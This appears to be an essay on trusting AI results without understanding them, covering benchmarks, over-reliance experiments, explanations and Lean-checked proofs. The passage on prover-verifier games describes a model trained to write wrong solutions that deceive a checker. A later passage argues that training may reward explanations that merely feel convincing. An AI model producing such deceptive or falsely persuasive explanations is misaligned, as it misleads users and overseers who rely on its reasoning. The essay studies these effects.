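One failure in 50 is 2%, but an exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%. A physicist who gave Astra 10,000 similar calculations could therefore expect anywhere from about five wrong answers to about 1,060. Without web access, Astra failed four problems in 50, for which the interval is 2.2% to 19.2%. The two intervals overlap a good deal, and Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

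These intervals are wide because 50 problems is a small sample, and they apply only to problems like those in the test. The organisers invited experts they knew, asked for problems with definite answers that were easy to verify and hard to guess, and left out important open questions. Astra's record is therefore strong evidence that it can do calculations of this kind, but weak evidence that it can choose a worthwhile question, which Chandra and colleagues think current agents do poorly. With web access, Astra failed only one problem, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. No other agent solved that problem either. If failures are concentrated in problems of this sort, a physicist who often works on them will see a failure rate far above 2%.

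Astra's score was lower at first because the organisers marked several more of its answers wrong. They then consulted the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers proved right.

A test like this measures how often a system agrees with an answer key. That is close to the system's accuracy as long as the system is much worse than the experts who wrote the key. But suppose the experts are wrong on 4% of problems and the system on 1%, independently. Out of 1,000 problems, the experts and the system will disagree on about 50, and the experts will be wrong on about 40 of those. The system will appear about 95% accurate when it is 99% accurate, and anyone who always sides with the experts will be wrong in most of the disagreements.

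The organisers checked again because Astra and the experts disagreed. If both had used the same mistaken formula from the literature, they would have agreed, and probably nobody would have noticed. Some experts had also used AI tools to help solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes a little more likely. Only people who understood the physics could find the errors in the key. Physicists can rely on Astra's record without following its calculations, but somebody had to understand those calculations to establish that record.

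### Pictures of a black hole

Astronomers who photograph black holes, such as the one in the galaxy M87, have no known correct image to compare theirs with. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world to get roughly the resolution of a single dish as wide as the Earth. The dishes sample the signal at only a few points, so many very different images fit the same data. Software has to fill the gaps using assumptions, for example that the image is smooth.

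Doboszewski and Elder explain how the astronomers came to trust their images anyway. The astronomers used several imaging methods and varied the settings of each. A ring appeared repeatedly, but the bright spots on it moved when the method changed. The team therefore accepted the ring and treated the positions of the spots as products of the software. The evidence was somewhat less uniform for our galaxy's black hole, Sagittarius A*. The images fell into four groups, three of which showed a ring.

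As of July 2026, the Event Horizon Telescope team had not used machine learning for its official images. It has good reason to consider doing so, because data are arriving faster than people can analyse them. The first image, published in 2019, used observations from 2017. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust an opaque learned method if its training data cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and if researchers track any bias it introduces and test it in areas that other methods have already explored. If they want to use it beyond those areas, its results must agree with those of independent methods.

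The search for asteroids in old Hubble Space Telescope images shows how trust without understanding can be warranted. Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, and researchers used these to train a classifier, which then picked out 2,487 possible new ones. The researchers examined them and confirmed 1,701, or about two-thirds. Accepting the classifier's output unchecked would have led to many mistakes, but the whole procedure was trustworthy because people could recognise a trail when they saw one.

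A model can be accurate on one set of data and fail on another. Researchers trained a neural network to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from the properties of a single galaxy, and it was accurate to within about 10%. When they gave it galaxies from a different set of simulations, it could not make the estimate at all. Thousands more tests on the first set would have lengthened its record of success without revealing this weakness. Nobody knows for certain why it failed, because the network is opaque.

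Doboszewski and Elder are also cautious about PRIMO, which produced an image of the M87 black hole twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO learned from more than 30,000 snapshots of simulated black holes and uses them to fill in detail that the telescope could not resolve. It is less opaque than methods that use deep neural networks. But its simulations use a black hole mass that comes partly from the 2019 image, and it analyses the same 2017 data, so agreement with the earlier image would be only weak confirmation. No independent method can yet check the extra detail.

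Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. If three methods each independently produce a certain false feature one time in ten, all three will produce it together only one time in 1,000. If they share the simulation that causes the mistake, they could all produce it together one time in ten. Astronomers can judge whether methods are independent only if they know something about how each was made. Doboszewski and Elder seem right that there is little need for learned imaging methods to be interpretable when the conditions they set are met, but those conditions require people to understand a good deal about the surrounding methods.

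### Checking an answer without understanding it

People can sometimes check an answer directly, in which case they don't need to know how reliable its source has been. Suppose a machine reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97. Anyone can confirm this in under a minute by multiplying the two numbers. Finding them by trying the primes in order would take 23 divisions. For numbers with hundreds of digits, finding the factors can take enormous amounts of computing, while multiplying them remains easy.

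The multiplication does not explain where the factors of 8,051 come from. Someone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7², and therefore (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), can see this and can use the same idea to factor 8,091, which is 90² − 3². Someone who only checked the first answer would have to start again for 8,091, but has no less reason to trust the first answer. Premise 3 is therefore bad advice for answers that people can check.

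Many answers can't be checked quickly. A driver can measure the length of a delivery route, but to confirm that no shorter route exists, she might have to repeat the whole search. Other checks are easy only for experts. In one of the physics problems, two weaker agents used formulas from a published paper that were correct for five dimensions, but the problem had four. Chandra and colleagues thought errors of this kind would have been obvious to an expert. The same calculation might look sound to anyone else.

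An argument can help people check an answer even if the machine didn't use that argument to find it. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) distinguishes the reasons that led to a decision from the reasons that support it, and argues that people can trust a model that nobody can explain if it has good supporting reasons. Claude gave supporting reasons when it said it had added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method.

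In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a language model to write solutions that people could check. Their paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a small model to judge whether solutions were correct. They trained a larger model to write correct solutions that the small one would accept and, in a separate role, wrong solutions that would fool it. Over several rounds, the small model became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also judged the solutions meant to help more accurately as training went on, though they judged the deceptive ones less accurately.

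A model that Kirchner and colleagues trained only to get the right answer was more accurate than one also trained to write checkable solutions, but people found its solutions harder to check. A developer might avoid this tradeoff by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers. Readers could check the rewritten solution equally well even if it differed from the original reasoning.

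Models have become far more accurate, but not always easier to monitor through their written reasoning. Monitoring a model this way is a different task from checking its solution. In mathematics, developers increasingly have models write formal proofs, which a program such as Lean can check line by line. People can then be confident that a proof is correct even if none of them could read it.

### What reliability cannot provide

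People may be owed an explanation even when a system has been perfectly tested. Buijsman divides the reasons for requiring explanations into those about outcomes and those about the fairness of the procedure. The reasons about outcomes matter because AI systems rarely make important decisions alone. In one experiment he cites, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake had help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people who had no help, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. Explanations might help people decide when to accept the system's answer. They can also help people challenge a mistaken decision and help developers correct the fault behind it.

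Reliability can in principle meet all these concerns, if testers measure the decisions people make with the system as well as the system's own accuracy. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions overall, there is no outcome-based reason to replace it with a less accurate process that people can explain.

The procedural reasons remain even if the outcomes are identical. Imagine that a bank's software rejects 1,000 loan applications and is right about 990 of them. An applicant who believes she is one of the other ten cannot use the 99% figure to show it. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to speak up for themselves, which includes planning how to get what they want and contesting decisions afterwards. Buijsman discusses others who appeal to people's control over their own lives, to patients' dignity, and to the principle that those who hold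 power over others must be able to justify it. Better accuracy would leave fewer people with a legitimate complaint, but it would not give them a reason they could examine or dispute. Publishing the software's aims and error rates would help people object to the system as a whole, but this applicant still would not know why the bank turned her down.

Buijsman thinks banks and hospitals can keep using opaque AI as long as they can explain the *decision*, which they can often do by giving the AI a different role. In one health insurance scheme, software automatically pays claims that score high enough. An employee examines the rest without seeing any AI advice, so anyone whose claim is rejected can get reasons from the person who rejected it.

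His example from breast cancer screening is less convincing. A Swedish study replaced one of the usual two radiologists with an AI system, and sent a woman for further tests if either the remaining radiologist or the AI flagged her scan. Doctors could use those tests to explain the eventual diagnosis. But if only the AI had flagged her scan, nobody could tell her why, and she would have to decide whether to go back to the hospital knowing only how often the system was right.

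## How explanations change reliance, and when they mislead

If only the AI has flagged a woman's scan, she might find it easier to decide whether to return to the hospital if the system explained why, for example by marking a patch of tissue and describing its shape. The explanation would probably make her more willing to return, but it might do so just as much when the AI was wrong. Explanations improve decisions only if they lead people to trust correct advice more than incorrect advice, and in many experiments they have failed to do this.

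### Accepting more advice and judging it better

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) uses "misuse" for relying on automation where its assumptions do not hold, and "disuse" for rejecting it when it could help. Appropriate reliance avoids both. When a system gives advice, this means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. This standard is based only on outcomes, so someone who follows a rare wrong answer from a source with an excellent record has over-relied, even though her trust was warranted. Because a single case is weak evidence of a person's judgement, researchers compare how often people accept right and wrong advice over many cases.

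Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80. Its users accept 75% of the right advice, which gives them 60 correct decisions. They accept half of the 20 wrong answers and reject the other 10. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer leaves the right one, so they get 70 cases right in total. The developers then add an explanation, and users accept 90% of the right advice and 85% of the wrong advice. They now get 75 cases right, 72 by accepting right advice and 3 by rejecting wrong advice.

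| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that users accept | 75% | 90% |
| Wrong advice that users accept | 50% | 85% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases | 70 | 75 |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right in 50 of 100 cases | 62.5 | 52.5 |

The users' score went up even though they had become much worse at telling right advice from wrong. With the explanation, users make 15 more correct decisions for every 100 pieces of right advice and 35 fewer for every 100 pieces of wrong advice, so the explanation raises their score only if the AI is right more than 70% of the time. With the better AI, users could have got 80 cases right by accepting all its advice without reading anything.

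In many early experiments, explanations could look useful just by leading people to follow the AI's advice more often, because the AI alone did better than people with its help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed studies in which people decided better when an AI explained its advice, and found that the AI alone would have done better still in almost all of them. In one study, people estimating house prices were off by an average of $331,000 without help and $232,000 with a model's help, while the model alone was off by an average of $200,000.

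### Good arguments for wrong answers

Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments with AI systems that were about as accurate as the participants. The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Those with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a short argument for the recommended answer to a law school question.

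On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence did better than either, at 89%. Highlighting the words that supported the recommendation did not change this significantly (88%). Explanations also made no significant difference to overall accuracy on book reviews and law school questions. But on beer reviews and law school questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly offset each other, much as they would in the example above if the AI were right in 70 cases.

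No program at the time could write good explanations for the law school questions, so one of the researchers wrote them, including an argument for each wrong option. Wrong advice therefore came with a competent argument, of the kind language models now routinely write.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, people who saw highlighted words did about 5% better than those who saw only the confidence score. Most people working alone had judged these reviews correctly, so the AI's mistakes were probably obvious, and participants may have learned to ignore it. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the best evidence for the opposite verdict whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

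The confidence score contained no reasons, yet it was enough for people to do better than the AI. To catch mistakes, they apparently needed to know when to doubt the AI more than why it had given an answer. But this works only if the score is a good guide to accuracy. The model's raw scores were not, so the researchers had to correct them first.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Highlighted words only approximate what a model does, so people might do better if they could see how it actually works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them. The shorter version of the formula added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant.

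People who saw the short formula were better at guessing what the model would predict for a new flat, so in that sense they understood the model better. But they did not follow its predictions for ordinary flats any more closely, even though copying them would have made their errors smaller on average.

The researchers then showed everyone a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula values it at $700,000 more than the same flat with one bathroom, and anyone who could see the formula could work this out. Yet people who saw the formula corrected the inflated price less than people who saw only the prediction. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices divided by ten to match typical American ones.

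Two further experiments suggest why. When people estimated the prices of all the flats before they learned about the model, seeing its formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. The effect also essentially disappeared when a message warned people that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked how unusual the flat was. People who could guess the model's prediction may also have fixed on that number before they thought about the price themselves.

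The participants were not estate agents, and the researchers had made up the three-bathroom flat, so it had no true price. But an unfaithful explanation cannot explain the result, because the formula was the model itself. The formula did help the researchers work out which flats the model would overprice, but they had time to study it and were looking for its weaknesses, while the participants were trying to price one flat after another.

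### Making mistakes easier to catch

Checking an explanation can take as much effort as doing the task. If an AI answers a question about a passage and explains its answer, a reader may have to read the passage to judge the explanation, and by then she could have answered the question herself. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh this effort against what they gain from being right, and that many earlier studies found no benefit from explanations because the explanations saved little work.

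Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw an explanation in the form of the AI's route drawn on the maze, which went through a wall if the suggestion was wrong. On small and medium-sized mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, which are tedious to solve by eye, it reduced this over-reliance.

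The same route written out as "left, up, right" and so on did no better than a suggestion with no explanation, presumably because written directions through a maze are hard to follow. In a small exploratory study, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Over-reliance therefore seems to be partly a decision about effort, not only a failure to think clearly.

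Like the factors of 8,051, the drawn route is much easier to check than to find. But the researchers designed these studies so that every wrong suggestion came with a visibly broken explanation. The law school experiment instead paired wrong answers with arguments that looked sound. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it lets people spot mistakes with an amount of effort they are willing to make. Whether a real system's explanations do this depends on the subject and on how much the user knows.

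Changing when people see the advice can also help. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them. It identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestions and explanations immediately. In the others, they had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the advice.

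When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people accepted its choice 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with those meant to make them think. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the others. People who had no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so even the better designs left people worse off than no help when the AI was wrong. Over all the questions, both kinds of design raised success about equally, from 42% to 56 or 57%. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that encouraging people to think also made them accept less of the AI's correct advice.

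Participants who said they trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, and so did those who said they would like to use the system often. A company that chose between designs by asking users which one they trusted could easily pick one that helps them less. Making people think also helped some more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort improved from 2% to 11% on the full task, which included finding the ingredient to replace and choosing the best replacement. Other people got better at finding the ingredient but did not improve significantly on the full task.

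### Explanations from language models

A language model usually explains its answer without being asked, and it can make the explanation almost any length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o were to be right. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation. The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and calculating how often a person had rated the right one as more likely to be correct. Guessing would score 50%.

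People scored 59 or 60% when they saw the models' usual explanations. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers, which users do not normally see, scored 75 to 78%. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it.

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest versions gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the statistical test favoured no real difference. The extra words worked like the padding in the imagined blight app experiment.

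The models' wording helped people more than their arguments did. People gave lower estimates of the chance that an answer was right when its explanation began with a statement that the model was not sure. The researchers then selected the collected responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability. With these, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, as most of them knew too little about the subjects. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model would have been right in 39%.

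Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones in that study, but people's reactions to long explanations are less likely to change. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from an invented model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

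| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a trial, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources alone made reliance more appropriate by increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones.

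The best design still depends on how accurate the model is. Theta was right half the time, and people who saw only sources got about 53% of the questions right, compared with 48% for those who saw only explanations. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had agreed with it at the same rates, those who saw only explanations would have done better, with about 72% right compared with 69% for sources alone. The two designs would do equally well at an accuracy of about 75%. As models improve, explanations that make people more compliant will look better in tests of this kind, even if they don't help people find the remaining mistakes. Someone who accepted every answer from the 90% model would get 90% right, which is better than with any of these designs.

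Sources helped even though participants seldom opened them. Participants clicked on a link about a quarter of the time when they had one, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37% of the questions right and those who didn't got 24%. More careful people may click more, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate. Links to bad sources might make an answer seem just as authoritative without helping readers correct it.

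Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the answers with these explanations, compared with 83.3% of the other explained wrong answers. So they noticed some of the contradictions but mostly accepted the answers anyway. If a model still made mistakes but no longer contradicted itself, people would lose even this clue.

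### Why an imitation of understanding satisfies people

Theta's explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a right answer without an explanation, 71.4% of participants said they would probably ask a follow-up question, compared with 28.2% when it gave an explanation. Explanations caused a similar drop, from 65.3% to 27.6%, when the answer was wrong and there was an error to find.

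In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that this happens because people treat the feeling of clarity, which normally comes with understanding, as a sign that they have looked into a matter for long enough. They need a sign like this because nobody has time to investigate everything. But the feeling can occur without understanding, so anyone who can produce it artificially can get people to stop thinking before they discover what is wrong with an idea.

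Real understanding makes it easier to classify things, see connections and explain them to others. Nguyen argues that a manipulator can therefore offer people a system of ideas that makes all this feel easy, and that the manipulator has an advantage over an honest teacher because the ideas don't have to be true. His examples include conspiracy theories, which seem to connect everything, and the simple scores bureaucracies use to measure complicated values.

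With language models, something similar could happen without a manipulator. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their responses, and Kim and colleagues think this is probably why models explain so much, since people prefer longer and more detailed responses. If raters reward explanations for making them feel that they understand, training will favour explanations that produce that feeling, and will favour real understanding only as far as raters can tell the difference.

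People often can't tell the difference even in their own case. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002. They asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell because people had discovered gaps they hadn't noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Cadario and colleagues later used much the same method in their study of medical algorithms.

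The illusion is stronger for mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures. A person who doesn't know the capital of a country notices that no name comes to mind. She gets no such warning when she doesn't know how a zip works, because she uses one every day and can see most of its parts. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people replace a hard question with an easier one. Someone connecting a phone to a speaker may ask how it works when she only wants to know which button to press. Once she learns that, she may feel she understands the mechanism too.

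Similarly, a person who reads an AI's explanation can easily tell whether she followed each sentence, but may not be able to tell whether she could use the explanation in a new case. She could find out by testing herself on the abilities Alison Hills lists, but if she already feels satisfied, she has no reason to.

A reason with no content can sometimes persuade people. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the request was for five copies, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when the person said she was in a rush, and 93% agreed when she said only "because I have to make copies". For 20 copies, however, 24% agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none, while 42% agreed when she said she was in a rush.

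Doing a stranger a favour is different from believing an answer, so the photocopier study is only a rough guide to how people treat AI. But the difference between its results for five copies and for 20 is consistent with the maze studies, in which people were more careful when more money was at stake. An empty explanation is most likely to succeed when the listener has little to lose, as in much everyday use of chatbots and in most online experiments, which pay participants a few dollars.

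The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the prediction that people will settle for explanations that only seem to explain. Longer and more fluent explanations make people more confident without making them better judges. But people did respond when a route went through a wall and, to some extent, when figures contradicted the conclusion. They can use the content of an explanation when its faults are easy to see and they have some reason to look for them.

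### Illusions of understanding among scientists

Scientists have more training in finding faults, but they may also overestimate how much they understand. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) examined the roles that researchers had proposed for AI, such as summarising the literature, standing in for human participants, analysing data and reviewing papers. They warned that scientists who trust AI in these roles could fall into three kinds of illusion.

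Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. For example, a scientist might train a model that predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy and come to believe that she understands the phenomenon, when she only has a good predictor. The network that predicted the motions of planets but got the forces wrong could have misled physicists in this way.

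In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis, but they are considering only those that suit their AI tools. Messeri and Crockett point to an earlier example from the social sciences. As online studies became popular, researchers relied more on self-reports and less on observing behavior, because questionnaires are easy to put online. A psychologist who replaces participants with a language model can ask it thousands of questions in an afternoon, and may overlook questions that only observation could answer.

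An AI tool's output reflects its training data and its makers' choices. The illusion of objectivity is the mistaken belief that the tool has no point of view, or that it can represent everyone's. For example, if a researcher has a model answer a survey as 1,000 imaginary citizens, the answers may look like a cross-section of the public while leaving out people who rarely write online.

The evidence is strongest for the illusion of explanatory depth. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people rated their understanding of a phenomenon higher after learning only that scientists understood it. People who searched the internet for explanations and students who answered test questions with an AI's help also overestimated what they knew. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that experts can have the illusion too, and Bansal and colleagues mention research in which explanations misled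 data scientists into trusting faulty models. These findings make it likely that scientists can overestimate what they have learned from an AI, but they do not show how often this happens in a laboratory.

Messeri and Crockett rely more on history and the sociology of science for the illusions of exploratory breadth and objectivity. They argue, for instance, that when most scientists came from similar backgrounds, they mistook their shared point of view for a neutral one. This is a good reason to expect the same mistake with AI. But a tool can be biased without anyone having an illusion about it, so to show that an illusion exists, researchers would also have to find out what scientists believe about their tools.

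Messeri and Crockett do not expect better models to solve the problem, and think more convincing ones could make it worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* similarly predicts that people will think they know more as answers become easier to get, because they tend to mistake what they could easily look up with a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge.

In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (2026), the psychologist Daniel Heck is more doubtful that scientists generally suffer from such illusions. He points out that every scientific explanation is incomplete, since any event has more causes than a theory can include. Scientists who treat their explanations as provisional and try to refute them know this. Heck recommends formal models, which state a theory in mathematical terms, and preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and plans before collecting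 data.

Heck is right that an incomplete explanation is not an illusion if the person who holds it knows it is incomplete. His remedies also resemble Rozenblit and Keil's method, because a scientist who has to write out every step of a theory may discover that she cannot. Preregistration is less reliable when an AI supplies the predictions. A scientist could preregister the output of her 97% accurate model, see it confirmed and still have no idea why the phenomenon occurs. To test her understanding, she would have to predict what happens under changed conditions without consulting the model.

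Researchers could turn this into a direct test of the illusion of explanatory depth by having one group of scientists study a phenomenon with an AI model and another group study it without one. Both groups would rate their understanding and then predict the results of new experiments without any help. If the scientists who had used the AI rated their understanding higher but predicted no better, they would have the illusion. If they also predicted better, the AI would have taught them something, as AlphaZero apparently did with the four grandmasters.

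## Mathematics in 2026: proofs that are checked but not understood

A scientist who cannot follow an AI model's prediction has reason to be uneasy both because it may be wrong and because, even if it is right, she has not learned why. In most sciences it is hard to tell which of these bothers people. It is easier in mathematics, because once a computer has checked every step of a proof, there is hardly any doubt that the theorem is true. Mathematicians who are still dissatisfied must want something besides the answer. In 2026, AI systems produced many computer-checked proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most important open problem in mathematics.

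### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians first argued about this fifty years ago. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by supposing that some maps need a fifth colour and studying the smallest of them. Such a map cannot contain a region with only three neighbours. If it did, a mathematician could shrink that region away, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the region back in a colour its neighbours don't use. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that the smallest map had to contain at least one of them. A computer then ruled out each arrangement with a more complicated version of the same argument, so no map needs five colours.

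Nobody could check by hand all of the computer's work in the proof of the four-color theorem. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this brought experiment into mathematics. A reader can check every step of a traditional proof for herself, but mathematicians accepted a crucial step of this one because a machine had produced a certain result, much as physicists accept a measurement. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem partly from experience, whereas philosophers had usually thought that proof made experience unnecessary.

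He was right that anyone who accepts the theorem relies on a physical machine. But a mathematician who checks a 300-page proof by hand relies on her memory and attention, which also fail, so the difference may be one of degree. And people can make this kind of experiment much more reliable, as they later did for this theorem by writing a formal proof that a separate program could check.

That did little to satisfy the mathematicians who, as Thurston reported, had wanted a reason for the result and had seldom doubted it. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, points out that people at least understood the strategy, because they had devised it and left only the tedious part to the computer. Haken asked "who wanted to see" the full proof, which he thought the computer could print on perhaps 30,000 pages.

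### What Lean checks and what it leaves out

A formal proof spells out every step in a logical language, down to the foundations of mathematics. To show that two even numbers have an even sum, a mathematician usually just writes 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). A formal proof must also cite the rule for factoring out the 2, which has its own proof from the definitions of addition and multiplication. To avoid repeating these steps, people collect proved theorems in libraries. Mathlib, the main library for the proof-checking program Lean, contains nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

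Writing formal proofs used to be slow. The formal version of Hales's own theorem about stacking spheres took about 20 years of human work. AI systems can now do most of this translation, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its system had written in 11 days.

Lean checks proofs with a program called the kernel, which applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. People can therefore know that a step is valid without knowing how a model found it. But they still have to trust the kernel and make sure that the theorem Lean checked is the one they care about.

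In his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, tells readers to check whether the formal statement matches the theorem, whether the code runs without errors, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean's kernel. The last check matters because Lean has had a "soundness bug", a fault that could let it accept a false proof.

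Errors in the statement are easy to make. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake would do no harm, since Lean would reject any proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a definition accidentally required a whole number greater than 0 and less than 1, no number would meet it, so Lean would accept a short proof of almost any claim about "all such numbers".

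Even the statements of some theorems are too long to check at a glance. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in October, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it, presumably because a wrong definition would have made the statement false.

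Readers may also overestimate what Lean has checked. Of the results OpenAI published in October, 290 came with Lean code, but in around 38 of these the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Even when the code proves the right theorem, it may use a different argument from the paper's, so the theorem can be certain while the explanation people read is unchecked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found this mismatch between code and paper in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

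### A proof that number theorists could follow

The two most important AI proofs of the autumn both concern prime numbers. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula overestimates this by only 38,263. How large such errors can become depends on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the points where it equals zero. Each relevant zero adds a ripple to the count of primes up to *x*, which grows roughly like *x* to the power β, where β is the zero's real part. Under the Riemann hypothesis, β is ½ for all of these zeros, so the error never grows much faster than the square root of *x*.

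The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that β never exceeds some fixed number below 1. If that number were 0.9, the largest possible error, as a share of *x*, would roughly halve each time *x* grew a thousandfold. Under the full hypothesis, it would shrink to about a thirtieth of its previous size. Until 2026, nobody had proved that any such number exists.

OpenAI released 377 results on 6 October, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that within two weeks number theorists could say a good deal about how the proof worked. It connected old concepts in a way nobody had noticed, though they had expected a proof to need new ones. Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Maksym Radziwiłł said that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already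 follow from this weaker version.

The proof relied in part on techniques that Dunn and Radziwiłł had pioneered, which must have made it easier for them to follow. Like the passenger whose train was late, they already knew most of what the explanation relied on. Because the argument was in terms they knew, they could extract the idea themselves without learning anything about how OpenAI's model worked.

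### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable account of the argument. Reading the code at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take more than 23 working years.

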